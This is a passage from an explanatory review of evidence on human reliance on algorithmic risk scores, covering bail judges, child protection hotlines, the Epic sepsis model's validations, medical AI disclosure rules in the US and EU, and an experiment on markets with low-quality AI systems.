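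Small bonuses had little effect in the speed-dating and chest X-ray experiments, though Irlenbusch cites work in which performance pay and tournaments made people rely on an algorithm more than fixed pay did. Bonuses also do little to reproduce the responsibility people bear for decisions at work. In research that Irlenbusch reviews, experienced workers resisted algorithmic advice partly because they felt accountable for the consequences of accepting bad advice. In another experiment, people were treated more leniently after a bad outcome if they had delegated the task to a machine that failed than if they had decided themselves. Fear of blame could therefore lead a professional to override an algorithm, or to follow it so that the algorithm is blamed instead. Managers also overrode algorithms to pursue aims other than accuracy, which would look like poor judgement in an experiment that scores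 only right answers.

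## What records of real decisions show: bail judges and child protection workers

Courts and child protection agencies have used risk scores for years. Their records show how judges and child protection workers respond to algorithmic advice when a mistake can jail someone needlessly or leave a child in danger.

### Why overrides are hard to grade

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home before trial, and on what terms. Many judges see a score that predicts whether the defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again, often with a recommendation. If a judge releases someone the algorithm would have detained, and that person disappears, the override looks like a mistake. But if the judge detains someone the algorithm would have released, nobody learns whether the override was right, because a person in jail can't miss court or commit a crime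 outside. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It also affects child protection, because once an agency steps in, nobody learns what would have happened if it had left the family alone.

Researchers cannot safely assume that detained defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) explain in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges, that a judge may detain someone because of a fact missing from the data, such as a gang tattoo. Assuming that the two groups would behave alike ignores the knowledge that an override is supposed to add.

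Judges also override algorithms for reasons other than disagreement about risk. A lenient judge may agree that a defendant is risky but still think the risk doesn't justify jail.

Courts that assign cases to judges more or less at random offer a way around both problems. Suppose two judges each receive 1,000 defendants from the same pool. The first releases everyone, and 150 (15%) miss court or are rearrested. The second releases 800, and 120 (also 15%) miss court or are rearrested. The second judge has chosen no better than chance, since 800 people picked at random would have had the same rate. Because the first judge released everyone, those cases also show how the algorithm would have done. If 96 of the 800 defendants with the lowest risk scores missed court or were rearrested, the algorithm's rate when releasing as many people as the second judge is 12%, three percentage points lower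 than the judge's.

Judges rarely release everyone. Researchers therefore plot each judge's release rate against the rate of misconduct among the people released, fit a line through the points, and extend it to a release rate of 100%.

### Sixty-two bail judges

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, applied this method to 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The city's algorithm uses facts such as age, prior arrests and pending charges to produce two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. It recommends detention when the new-arrest score is 6. Judges see the scores in a report that also includes information the algorithm does not use, such as the defendant's address, a detailed description of the charges and any warnings from a pretrial officer.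 They generally decide from this report, before a video hearing that lasts less than five minutes.

In 100 typical cases, the algorithm recommended release in about 84 and detention in 16. The judges detained about 10 of the 84 and released about 9 of the 16.

These overrides mostly did harm. Misconduct among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points higher, or about 15%, than it would have been if the algorithm had chosen the same number of people to release. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and that 69% did worse than if they had picked people at random. The 69% estimate is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 percentage points, compared with 6 for the 90% estimate.

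The averages show how experienced judges could do worse than chance. Of the defendants the judges released, 15.9% missed court or were rearrested. The extended line implies that 14.7% would have done so if the judges had released everyone. Since the judges released 83% of defendants, the rate among those they detained would have been only about 9%, lower than among those they released. But the margin of error is wide enough that the two groups may have been equally risky.

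The judges may have done worse than the algorithm because they were pursuing other aims. By law they could consider only the risk of misconduct, but they may have cared more about violent crime than about missed court dates, or been reluctant to jail certain people. Angelova and colleagues found similar results when they counted only missed court dates, only new crimes or only violent crimes. They also divided defendants by race, age, education and the severity of the charge, and in each group at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

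Cash bail is an objection that is harder to dismiss. Judges in this city often set an amount that the defendant must pay to go home, and Angelova and colleagues count defendants who pay as released and those who don't as detained. Release therefore depends partly on whether the defendant has money, so some of the judges' apparent failure to predict misconduct may be a failure to predict who could pay.

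### The judges who beat the algorithm

The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. This was probably not luck, since judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half too.

Angelova and colleagues compared the judges who were at least 90% likely to be worse than the algorithm with the rest, to find out what set the better judges apart. The misconduct rate under the weaker group was 3.5 percentage points higher than under the algorithm, and under the stronger group it was 1.5 points lower. The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often. Years of experience, race, gender, politics and legal training didn't predict which group a judge belonged to, but former police officers were less likely to be in the stronger group.

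Both groups also used the facts available to the algorithm in nearly the same way. Angelova and colleagues modeled each group's usual decisions from those facts alone, and the two models performed about equally well. The stronger judges did better than the model of their usual decisions, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs. It appears that when the stronger judges departed from their usual practice, they had found a real broken leg, in Meehl's sense, whereas the weaker judges had mostly imagined one. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a similar result from 2018, in which a model trained only to imitate bail judges reduced crime more than the judges did.

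The stronger and weaker judges seem to have paid attention to different things. The weaker judges were more reluctant to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, though neither fact is very useful for judging risk. They were more willing to release people who were accused of violence against an adult or whom the pretrial officer had warned about, even though these facts predict misconduct. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the stronger ones gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and financial resources, and less to demographic facts such as race.

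The weaker judges may also have overreacted to alarming news. After a hearing in which an unrelated defendant already on pretrial release was accused of a serious violent crime, their release rate was 5.6 percentage points lower over the next four shifts. The stronger judges' rate barely changed. The difference between the two groups is only just larger than chance might produce, and with only 62 judges, all these comparisons are better treated as clues than as an explanation.

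### Following a recommendation to avoid blame

The same judges responded strongly to the recommendation itself. The release rate dropped by nearly 14 percentage points between new-arrest scores of 5 and 6, where the recommendation switched from release to detention. The scores group together more detailed ones, so people just above and below the cutoff had almost the same predicted risk.

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a policy change in Kentucky to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the prediction behind it. Judges there already received a risk prediction for each defendant. From June 2011, when the predicted risk was low or moderate, they also received a recommendation not to require cash bail. High-risk cases got no such recommendation, so Albright used them to estimate what would have happened without the change.

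Decisions not to require cash bail rose by about 50% in low-risk and moderate-risk cases, and by about 40% in cases just below the high-risk line. Some of this increase may have come from the prediction, because the new policy also required judges to consider it and some had previously ignored it. Albright estimates that judges had already been using the prediction in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the cases in which they had not, the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% near the line. It also affected decisions about people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors, for whom the prediction could have given judges little new information.

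Albright's explanation is that the recommendation partly shielded judges from blame. If a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can share responsibility with whoever designed it. The selective labels problem makes this protection especially valuable, because the public can see a mistaken release but not a mistaken detention. Fear of blame might also explain why some judges became stricter after an unrelated defendant's arrest.

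The evidence that judges followed the recommendation to avoid blame is indirect. Albright shows that the recommendation changed decisions without adding much information about risk, but judges may also have read it as a sign of how much risk the state would accept. Either motive would give judges a reason to follow the advice that is unrelated to its accuracy. Court records can therefore show judges following an algorithm more often even when their opinion of its reliability hasn't changed.

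These effects may not last. Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025), in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, found that introducing risk scores in a large Texas county reduced pretrial detention by 8.5%, but that the effect disappeared within two months.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested from 2017 to 2019 whether the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used score based on age and criminal history, improves bail decisions. The court official saw the scores and a recommendation on whether to require cash bail in a random half of first hearings, and decided without them in the rest.

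*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,891 of these cases, about 40% of the total. It counts a decision as wrong if the judge released someone without bail who was then arrested again, or imposed bail on someone who would not have been arrested again without it. Nobody can observe the second kind of error directly, but the random split lets researchers measure whether the score changed how often judges made it.

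If each half has 1,000 defendants, some unknown number in each would stay out of trouble without bail, and that number is about the same in both because the split is random. The judge either correctly releases each of these people without bail or imposes bail unnecessarily. If the judge correctly releases 30 more of them when the score is available, about 30 fewer receive unnecessary bail. Researchers can count the correct releases, so they can work out the change in unnecessary bail without knowing who received it.

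Seeing the score made no detectable difference to either kind of error. The judge agreed with the recommendation in slightly under 70% of cases without seeing it, and about 6 percentage points more often after seeing it. An earlier analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found little overall effect on decisions. The best simple rule that Ben-Michael and colleagues found for when to show the judge the score would have reduced the share of wrong decisions by only about one percentage point.

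The trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* by Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), reached the same conclusion. Court officials moved modestly towards the recommendations. For example, among defendants with a new-crime score of 5 out of 6, they released 45% without cash bail when they saw the score and 58% when they didn't. But 28% of defendants were arrested for a new crime when the score was available and 27% when it wasn't. Missed court dates, days in jail and racial disparities also didn't change significantly.

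Griffin and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, the score may have separated high-risk from low-risk people poorly in Dane County, where people with high scores missed court only modestly more often than people with low ones. Second, bail may have little effect, since they estimate that it would change the behaviour of only about 5% of defendants. A weak effect could explain why crime didn't fall, but not why decisions became no more accurate. Ben-Michael and colleagues count unnecessary bail as an error whether or not bail deters anyone, so judges who chose better when to impose bail would have made fewer errors.

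Ben-Michael and colleagues also conclude that the algorithm alone would have done worse than the judge, which seems to contradict the results from the mid-Atlantic city. The results differ partly because the two groups of researchers compared people with algorithms in different ways. Angelova and colleagues asked how the algorithm would do if it released as many people as each judge did, which tests only how well it ranks defendants by risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues used the algorithm's actual recommendations, which called for cash bail more often than the judge did. An algorithm can rank people well and still recommend bail too readily. The conclusion that the judge did better also depends on a value judgement, because the evidence clearly favours the judge only if one unnecessary bail order counts as at least 1.78 times as bad as one release followed by a new crime.

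### Wrong scores at a child protection hotline

A technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, came closer than any of these courts to a direct test of whether people notice when a particular score is wrong. Workers at the county's child protection hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016 they saw a score from 1 to 20, which an algorithm calculated from public records to predict whether the child would enter foster care or be reported again. Workers needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss a report when the foster-care score was 18 or higher.

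Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the score workers saw was sometimes too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated the correct scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen.

The workers did not rely only on the faulty scores. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the reports whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. This seems to have been sensible, because more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others. Among reports that should have carried the highest-risk flag, workers investigated about the same share regardless of how low the displayed score was.

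Workers were worse at correcting scores that were too high. Below the top of the range, they investigated reports with inflated scores about as often as other reports with the same displayed score. At the top, they investigated 57% of the reports given the highest-risk flag by mistake, compared with 66% of all reports with that flag.

De-Arteaga and colleagues say the workers were apparently able to tell when a score was too low. A simpler interpretation is that the workers had formed their own view of the family. A worker who heard an alarming call and read an alarming file would want to investigate whatever the score was, even without suspecting a fault. Nothing in the researchers' account suggests that the workers had realized the system was broken. But the workers hadn't simply ignored the score. After its introduction, they investigated 71% of the reports that deserved the highest-risk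 flag, up from 58% of comparable reports before.

The recalculated scores may also make the workers look more successful than they were. Information about a family can change as a case develops, for instance when an investigator identifies a different adult as the abuser. If an investigation adds facts that raise the recalculated score, the original score will look too low in the cases the workers chose to investigate. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes mattered less than the database fault.

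Incorrect figures have influenced decisions more in other settings. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on Maryland judges who received miscalculated sentencing recommendations. For violent offences, the judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly lenient but discount those that were mistakenly harsh.

### A trial with hospital records

The faulty scores show that hotline workers could resist some errors, but not whether the algorithm helped them protect children. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) tested this in a randomised trial with a sample of 4,681 in another American county. Teams of about six social workers met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. For a random subset of families, they could look up a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the child would enter foster care within two years. The teams looked up the score in at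 least 73% of those decisions.

Grimon and Mills avoided the selective labels problem by using hospital records, which exist whether or not anyone investigated the family. When teams had access to the score, children's hospitalisations for injuries fell by 6 percentage points, or 29%. The number of investigations did not change, so the gain must have come from choosing different families to investigate. Differences in harm by race, sex and income roughly halved, and the teams investigated fewer low-scoring Black children with no measurable increase in harm.

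The teams did not achieve this by investigating more of the children with high scores. Their meeting notes show that when they had the score, they paid more attention to information it left out, such as who had custody and what was new in the latest allegation. Grimon and Mills suggest that because the score summarised the family's history, the teams could concentrate on the current report. The teams also recognised that some high-scoring children were at little risk.

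The trial gives stronger evidence that the algorithm helped the teams than that the teams beat the algorithm, although Grimon and Mills state in the abstract that the results confirm complementarity. The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone. Grimon and Mills instead estimated the best it could have done, and the teams with the score compared favourably, but the estimates are imprecise.

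*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* reports a newer trial in Northampton County. When supervisors saw a risk score, they arranged more services and foster care for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell. These supervisors' decisions moved closer to the algorithm's ranking, whereas the teams in the earlier trial improved without doing so. Later reports are less independent of the supervisors' decisions than hospital records are, since a child in foster care is no longer at home to be reported on.

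### Why these workers resisted errors

De-Arteaga and colleagues couldn't test why the hotline workers coped with wrong scores, but they suggest several reasons. The workers had heard the call and could open the original records, which were correct even when the score was not. They had learned to make these decisions before the algorithm existed. They could also disagree with it, although they needed a supervisor's approval in the highest-risk cases. Most laboratory participants have none of these advantages. The physicians who believed meaningless labels about an invented drug knew nothing else about the disease. The social workers in the trial by Grimon and Mills had also helped design their tool and knew which facts it left out.

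The bail judges also had other information, experience and freedom to disagree, but most of their overrides made things worse. The quality of the other information may partly explain the difference. A hotline call describes what is happening to a child now, which is information the algorithm doesn't have. A bail report adds details such as a missing telephone number, which are easy to notice but predict little. The social workers also decided in groups, while each judge decided alone.

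The study of hotline workers also used an easier test. De-Arteaga and colleagues tested whether workers departed from wrong scores more often than from right ones, while Angelova and colleagues tested whether judges' overrides did more good than harm. The second test is harder because, as in the example of 100 cases, a person can reject wrong advice more often than right advice and still do worse than the algorithm. If the studies had swapped tests, the hotline workers might have failed and some of the judges might have passed.

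If the hotline workers resisted the algorithm's errors because they had experience working without it, that resistance may not last. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired after the score came into use, who have never had to judge a family from the call and the records alone, would resist its errors equally well.

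## Published error rates and the rules that require them

A hotline worker or doctor doesn't have to learn an algorithm's error rate from experience if somebody has already measured it. But they need to be able to find the figure, and it has to be accurate for the people they deal with. Most of the evidence on both points comes from medicine, where regulators publish summaries of the devices they authorise and outsiders can use hospital records to check a manufacturer's figures.

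### Can users find an error rate?

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examined the public summaries of 691 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised between 1995 and July 2023. Only 24% of the summaries gave the device's sensitivity, the share of people with a condition whom it correctly flags. Only 22% gave its specificity, the share of people without the condition whom it correctly leaves unflagged. Only 6% gave the share of positive results that are true, which is what a doctor most needs to know when a result is positive.

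Newer devices do slightly better. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, found that of 168 devices authorised in 2024, 32% reported sensitivity and 29% reported both sensitivity and specificity. (The paper's discussion puts the second figure at less than a fifth, but its own count is 49 of 168.)

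The audits probably make the gap look larger than it is. Some devices on the FDA's list, such as a family of PET/CT scanners, use AI to process images rather than to detect disease, so sensitivity doesn't apply to them. A hospital that buys a device may also find figures in the manual that the public summary leaves out. Still, buyers will often have no figures for comparing products before they buy.

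The published figures can also be imprecise. Among the summaries that gave a sample size, the median was 300 people. If 30 of 300 people have a condition and the device flags 24 of them, its measured sensitivity is 80%, but the true figure could plausibly be between 61% and 92%. Evidence that patients end up healthier is even rarer. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* found that only three of all the devices authorised up to December 2025 had been tested for their effect on patients' health.

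### Why an accurate figure may mislead

Suppose a hospital alarm for sepsis has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90%. The table shows its results in three wards with 1,000 patients each.

| Patients with sepsis | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 120 | 80 | 60% |
| 70 | 42 | 93 | 31% |
| 20 | 12 | 98 | 11% |

The alarm is equally good at its job in all three wards, but as with the predicted flight delays, a warning means less where the event is rarer. If *p* is the share of patients with the condition, the share of alarms that are true is

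sensitivity × *p* / [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)]

A nurse who moves from the first ward to the third and trusts the alarm as much as before will trust it far too much. She can't tell this from the published sensitivity and specificity unless she also knows how common sepsis is in each ward and does the calculation. A published figure for the share of alarms that are correct would mislead her, because it applies only where sepsis is about as common as it was where the alarm was tested.

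### The Epic sepsis model

Sensitivity and specificity can also differ between hospitals, as they did for the best-known sepsis alarm. In 2018 Epic Systems, the leading American supplier of electronic patient records, released a model that calculates a patient's risk of sepsis from their record every 15 minutes. Epic built it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

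Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUC of only 0.63. The table shows what happened at the threshold the hospital used for alarms. (Its lower row and the false alarms follow from the published totals.)

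| | Stays with sepsis | Stays without sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alarm | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, although it raised an alarm in 18% of all stays. A patient's chance of having sepsis was 7% overall, 12% with an alarm and 5% without one. Staff would have needed to examine eight patients to find one with sepsis, even if they responded only to the first alarm for each patient. In most of the cases the model caught, doctors had already given antibiotics on time. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whose treatment was late, or about one for every 38 stays with an alarm.

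Epic objected that the analysis ignored the tuning a hospital should do before using the model, and that Michigan's threshold was low, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but missed even more cases. Changing the threshold couldn't have improved the AUC, which covers all thresholds. Tuning the model itself to local patients might have helped, and Epic's next version allowed for that.

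Most of the gap between the two sets of figures seems to come from what each side counted as a successful prediction. Karandeep Singh, who led the validation, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model was therefore trained to predict sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. Singh's team used a clinical definition and excluded scores produced after a clinician had intervened. He added that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but used a different definition of onset.

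A later test on 77,000 adults, described in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), showed how much timing matters. The AUC was 0.87 when the researchers counted scores from the whole hospital stay, 0.62 with only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 with only those from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The model was apparently picking up signs in the record that doctors already suspected sepsis. All three figures are correct, but a doctor who wants an early warning needs the last one.

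### What has changed since

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different kind of model, and hospitals can adjust it to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). To compare the health systems fairly, the researchers set the threshold in each one so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

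| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Threshold score | Specificity | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 96% | 20% |

This time, the independent results were close to or better than the AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. The new version outperformed the old one in all four systems, and its AUC fell only slightly when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

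But a hospital couldn't have predicted its own results from another's. At MetroHealth, 20% of alarms were true, even though sepsis was rarest there, which by the formula should have made its alarms the least reliable. Only about 6% would have been true if the model had had the same specificity as at Michigan, but it made far fewer false alarms at MetroHealth. Wong and colleagues think the model is better at detecting sepsis that patients already have when they arrive, which was more common at Emory and MetroHealth. The score threshold that caught 60% of cases also differed between hospitals, at 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory.

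*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests in which the old version's AUC varied even more, from 0.47 (slightly worse than guessing) to 0.83.

The 2026 results may overstate how well the new version performs, for two reasons. All four systems had adjusted it to their own patients, so the test didn't measure how it performs without that step. The researchers also had to leave out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arriving and had no blood count yet, because the model can't score them reliably. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed would lower the share of cases caught there from 60% to about 42%, though a prediction is of limited use for a patient who already meets the criteria.

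The number of alarms remains a problem. The model recalculates its score every 15 minutes, so one patient can cross the threshold many times. For every high score followed by sepsis within 12 hours, 20 to 34 others were not. Between one in eight and one in four high scores were followed by sepsis at some point during the rest of the hospital stay. Hospitals can silence repeat alarms for several hours, which reduces interruptions but doesn't make the remaining alarms more accurate.

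Hospitals also take time to replace old software with better versions. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, according to Epic, but more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

### Do hospitals test models on their own patients?

The Michigan researchers needed thousands of records to measure how well the model worked, far more than any one doctor sees. Hospitals have such records, and many say they use them to test their models. ONC, the US government's office for health information technology, reported in 2025 that 71% of American hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Of these, 82% had tested at least some of their models for accuracy on their own data, and 71% had tested all or most of them, up from 63% a year earlier. Fewer (57%) had checked all or most of their models for bias, meaning different error rates for different groups of patients.

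These figures may overstate how much hospitals know. About half of the hospitals surveyed responded, and ONC could adjust for size and ownership but not for the possibility that hospitals that test their models were more likely to respond. The survey also asked about tests on data from "your hospital or health system", so a small hospital could answer yes because a larger one in the same group had tested the model. The sepsis results show that the small hospital's own error rate might be very different. A test may also measure the wrong thing. For example, a hospital that checked the first Epic model on scores from the whole stay, as in the test that gave 0.87, would have concluded that it worked well.

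Among independent hospitals, 41% had tested all or most of their models for accuracy, compared with 76% of hospitals in larger groups. Few independent hospitals can spare a team of data scientists, so they depend more than other hospitals on what the developer tells them. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 74% of hospitals with predictive AI in 2025 used models from the company that supplied their records system.

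In the same survey, 77% of hospitals used generative AI, most often to write notes of conversations with patients. Sensitivity and specificity are hard to apply to such tools because a note can contain one invented symptom among twenty correct statements, and developers have not agreed on how to count such an error.

### What European law will require

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of high-risk systems to disclose the systems' accuracy, at least to the organisations that use them. Under Article 13, the instructions for use must give the level of accuracy that users can expect, the metric used to measure it, and any known circumstances that could change it. Where appropriate, they must also include the system's performance for particular groups of people. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, without setting a minimum, and repeats the requirement to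 state it in the instructions.

Article 14 requires developers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, disregard its output and stay aware of a possible tendency to rely on it too much ("automation bias"). Awareness may only partly prevent the errors this bias causes. In Skitka's flight simulator, warning people about such errors made them follow fewer wrong instructions but didn't help them notice what the aid had missed.

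Epic's original figures might have satisfied a rule that required only a number, since Epic had reported its results honestly under its own definition of sepsis. The duty to describe what could change the accuracy would have helped a hospital more, provided it led Epic to explain that it counted sepsis as starting when a clinician acted.

None of these articles applies yet. They were due to take effect for many systems in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's third chapter, which include Articles 13 to 15. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by their own safety laws, such as medical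 devices.

Many existing systems will have more time to comply or won't have to comply at all. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a stand-alone system on the market by December 2027 falls under the rules only if its developer later modifies it substantially. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030, whether or not they are modified.

Medical devices may become exempt from these duties. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a change to device law that would remove them from the Act's default requirements for high-risk systems, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*. The Digital Omnibus left devices under both the Act and device law, and MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association, now hopes the revision of device law will change that.

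### What American rules require

Nearly all AI devices reach the American market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Lin and colleagues point out that this route doesn't require independent clinical evidence for every new device, and that there is no fixed standard for which performance figures a maker must report. In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance, which makers don't have to follow, recommending that labels describe how an AI device was tested and how well it performed. The agency suggested a "model card", a short standardised summary, as one way to do this.

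A separate rule went further for software inside electronic health records, where Epic's model runs. In late 2023 ONC required developers of certified record systems to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool they supplied, covering how they had built, validated and maintained it. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) calls this the first federal transparency requirement for such tools. The rule potentially reached almost every hospital, since more than 96% use certified software, according to The National Law Review. The facts included the tool's performance on data like those the developer had used and on data from elsewhere, although a developer with no results from elsewhere could state that it had none.

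The requirement took effect at the start of 2025, and by the end of that year ONC had proposed to abolish it. The final rule, published on 28 October 2026, abolishes it from 28 December, although ONC dropped more than half of the removals it had proposed for other parts of the certification programme. The Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports that developers will no longer have to provide any of the 31 facts or follow the accompanying rules on managing risk. The National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* notes that they may still have duties under customer contracts, FDA rules and anti-discrimination law.

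### Should disclosure be compulsory?

According to the law firm Reed Smith, ONC opposed the model cards partly because nobody had shown them to be clinically useful. More generally, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* justified its proposed cuts by saying that the requirements covered features already common in the market, duplicated other rules or held back innovation.

Some evidence supports the complaint about usefulness. In the speed-dating experiments, a stated accuracy figure only modestly changed how much people relied on the algorithm, and a doctor cannot use an overall figure to identify which answers are wrong. An available figure can also mislead, as the sepsis model shows. Epic said that customers could find accuracy measurements on its website for users, and that administrators could see the model's formula and inputs on their own systems. Yet hundreds of hospitals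 adopted the model, and the first independent validation came about three years after its release.

But the requirement had been in force for only about a year when ONC proposed to end it, which left little time to show any benefit. It should also be judged by its value to the hospital staff who choose a model, set its threshold and decide whether to test it, because they have more use for 31 facts than a busy doctor does, and more time to read them. A California Attorney General (2026) letter opposing the change compares the cards to nutrition labels. Most shoppers may ignore such a label, but it can still help the few who check it, and it gives the maker a reason to care about what is on it.

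Some of the critics' own evidence also supports asking for better figures instead of none. A hospital considering the first sepsis model needed to know how Epic had defined sepsis, whether the test included scores from after treatment began, how common sepsis was among the test patients and which threshold Epic had used. With those facts, it could have seen that an AUC of 0.83 was little evidence that the model gave early warning. A developer could easily provide them, because it must establish them all to calculate the figure.

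The cost of compulsory disclosure is harder to judge. According to The Legal 500, ONC expects developers to spend the money they save on innovation rather than lower their prices, so hospitals would benefit only if this leads to better products. Hospitals that objected to the proposal feared that they would have to check the software themselves and bargain for information that the law now gives them. A large hospital group can require performance figures in its contract and test the model when it arrives, but an independent hospital is less likely to have the bargaining power or staff to do so.

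## Comparing one algorithm with another

If buyers can't tell good algorithms from bad ones, bad ones can drive good ones off the market. Suppose a good algorithm is worth $100 to a buyer and costs $70 to make, a bad one is worth $20 and costs $10, and half of those for sale are bad. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average value, $60. At that price the makers of good algorithms lose money and leave, so only bad algorithms remain and the price falls to $20. The economist George Akerlof described this process in 1970, using used cars as his example.

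### A market with bad systems

In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (2026), Erlei, Cau and colleagues tested how buyers behave in such a market. They gave 330 people, recruited online, ten decisions in each of three tasks: spotting skin cancer in photographs, approving loans and detecting fake hotel reviews. Participants could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Three, six or nine of the ten were bad, depending on the group. Participants earned 30 coins (about ten cents) for each right answer and learned after every decision whether their answer was right. The researchers then reshuffled the pool so that nobody could stick with a good system.

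Some participants saw only the systems' names, while others also saw a high or low accuracy label. All the good systems had a high label, but so did a third of the bad ones. The bad systems with high labels represented products that do well in tests but fail on new cases because their makers trained them on poor data. Participants could therefore rule out any system with a low label, but a high label only made a system more likely to be good. A last group of 30 people, who faced nine bad systems, also saw the quality of each system's data and could identify the good one with certainty.

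The set-up implies how often each way of choosing a system would give the right answer.

| Bad systems in ten | Choosing at random | Choosing one with a high accuracy label | Choosing one known to be good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 90% |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 90% |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 90% |

Erlei and colleagues expected people working alone to be correct about 55% of the time. With six bad systems, people should therefore delegate with the label but not without it. With nine bad systems, they should delegate only if they know which system is good.

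Without labels, participants learned little over 30 rounds. They overestimated the number of bad systems when there were few and underestimated it when there were many, so they delegated too little in the first case and too much in the second. Labels didn't change how often people delegated, but they helped people choose better systems. Over ten decisions, people with labels earned about 36 more coins when three systems were bad and 24 more when six were, or roughly one extra right answer. That gain almost made up for having six bad systems instead of three. When nine systems were bad, the gain was small enough that it could have been due to chance, and people still delegated far too often.

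With full information, people nearly always avoided the bad systems, but they delegated only 58% of their decisions. On average, they earned 147 coins less than if they had delegated everything, equivalent to about five right answers out of 30. Erlei and colleagues suggest that participants overrated their own judgement (as in the game-show experiment), wanted to stay in control or still distrusted the systems, but the experiment didn't test these explanations.

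The experiment covers only half of Akerlof's argument, because prices were fixed and sellers couldn't leave. The bad systems were also unrealistically bad. On a yes-or-no question, a system that is right 15% of the time is more useful than a coin toss, because anyone who knows its accuracy can reverse its answers and be right 85% of the time. Real products usually differ by much less, so buyers would find it even harder to tell good ones from bad ones by experience.

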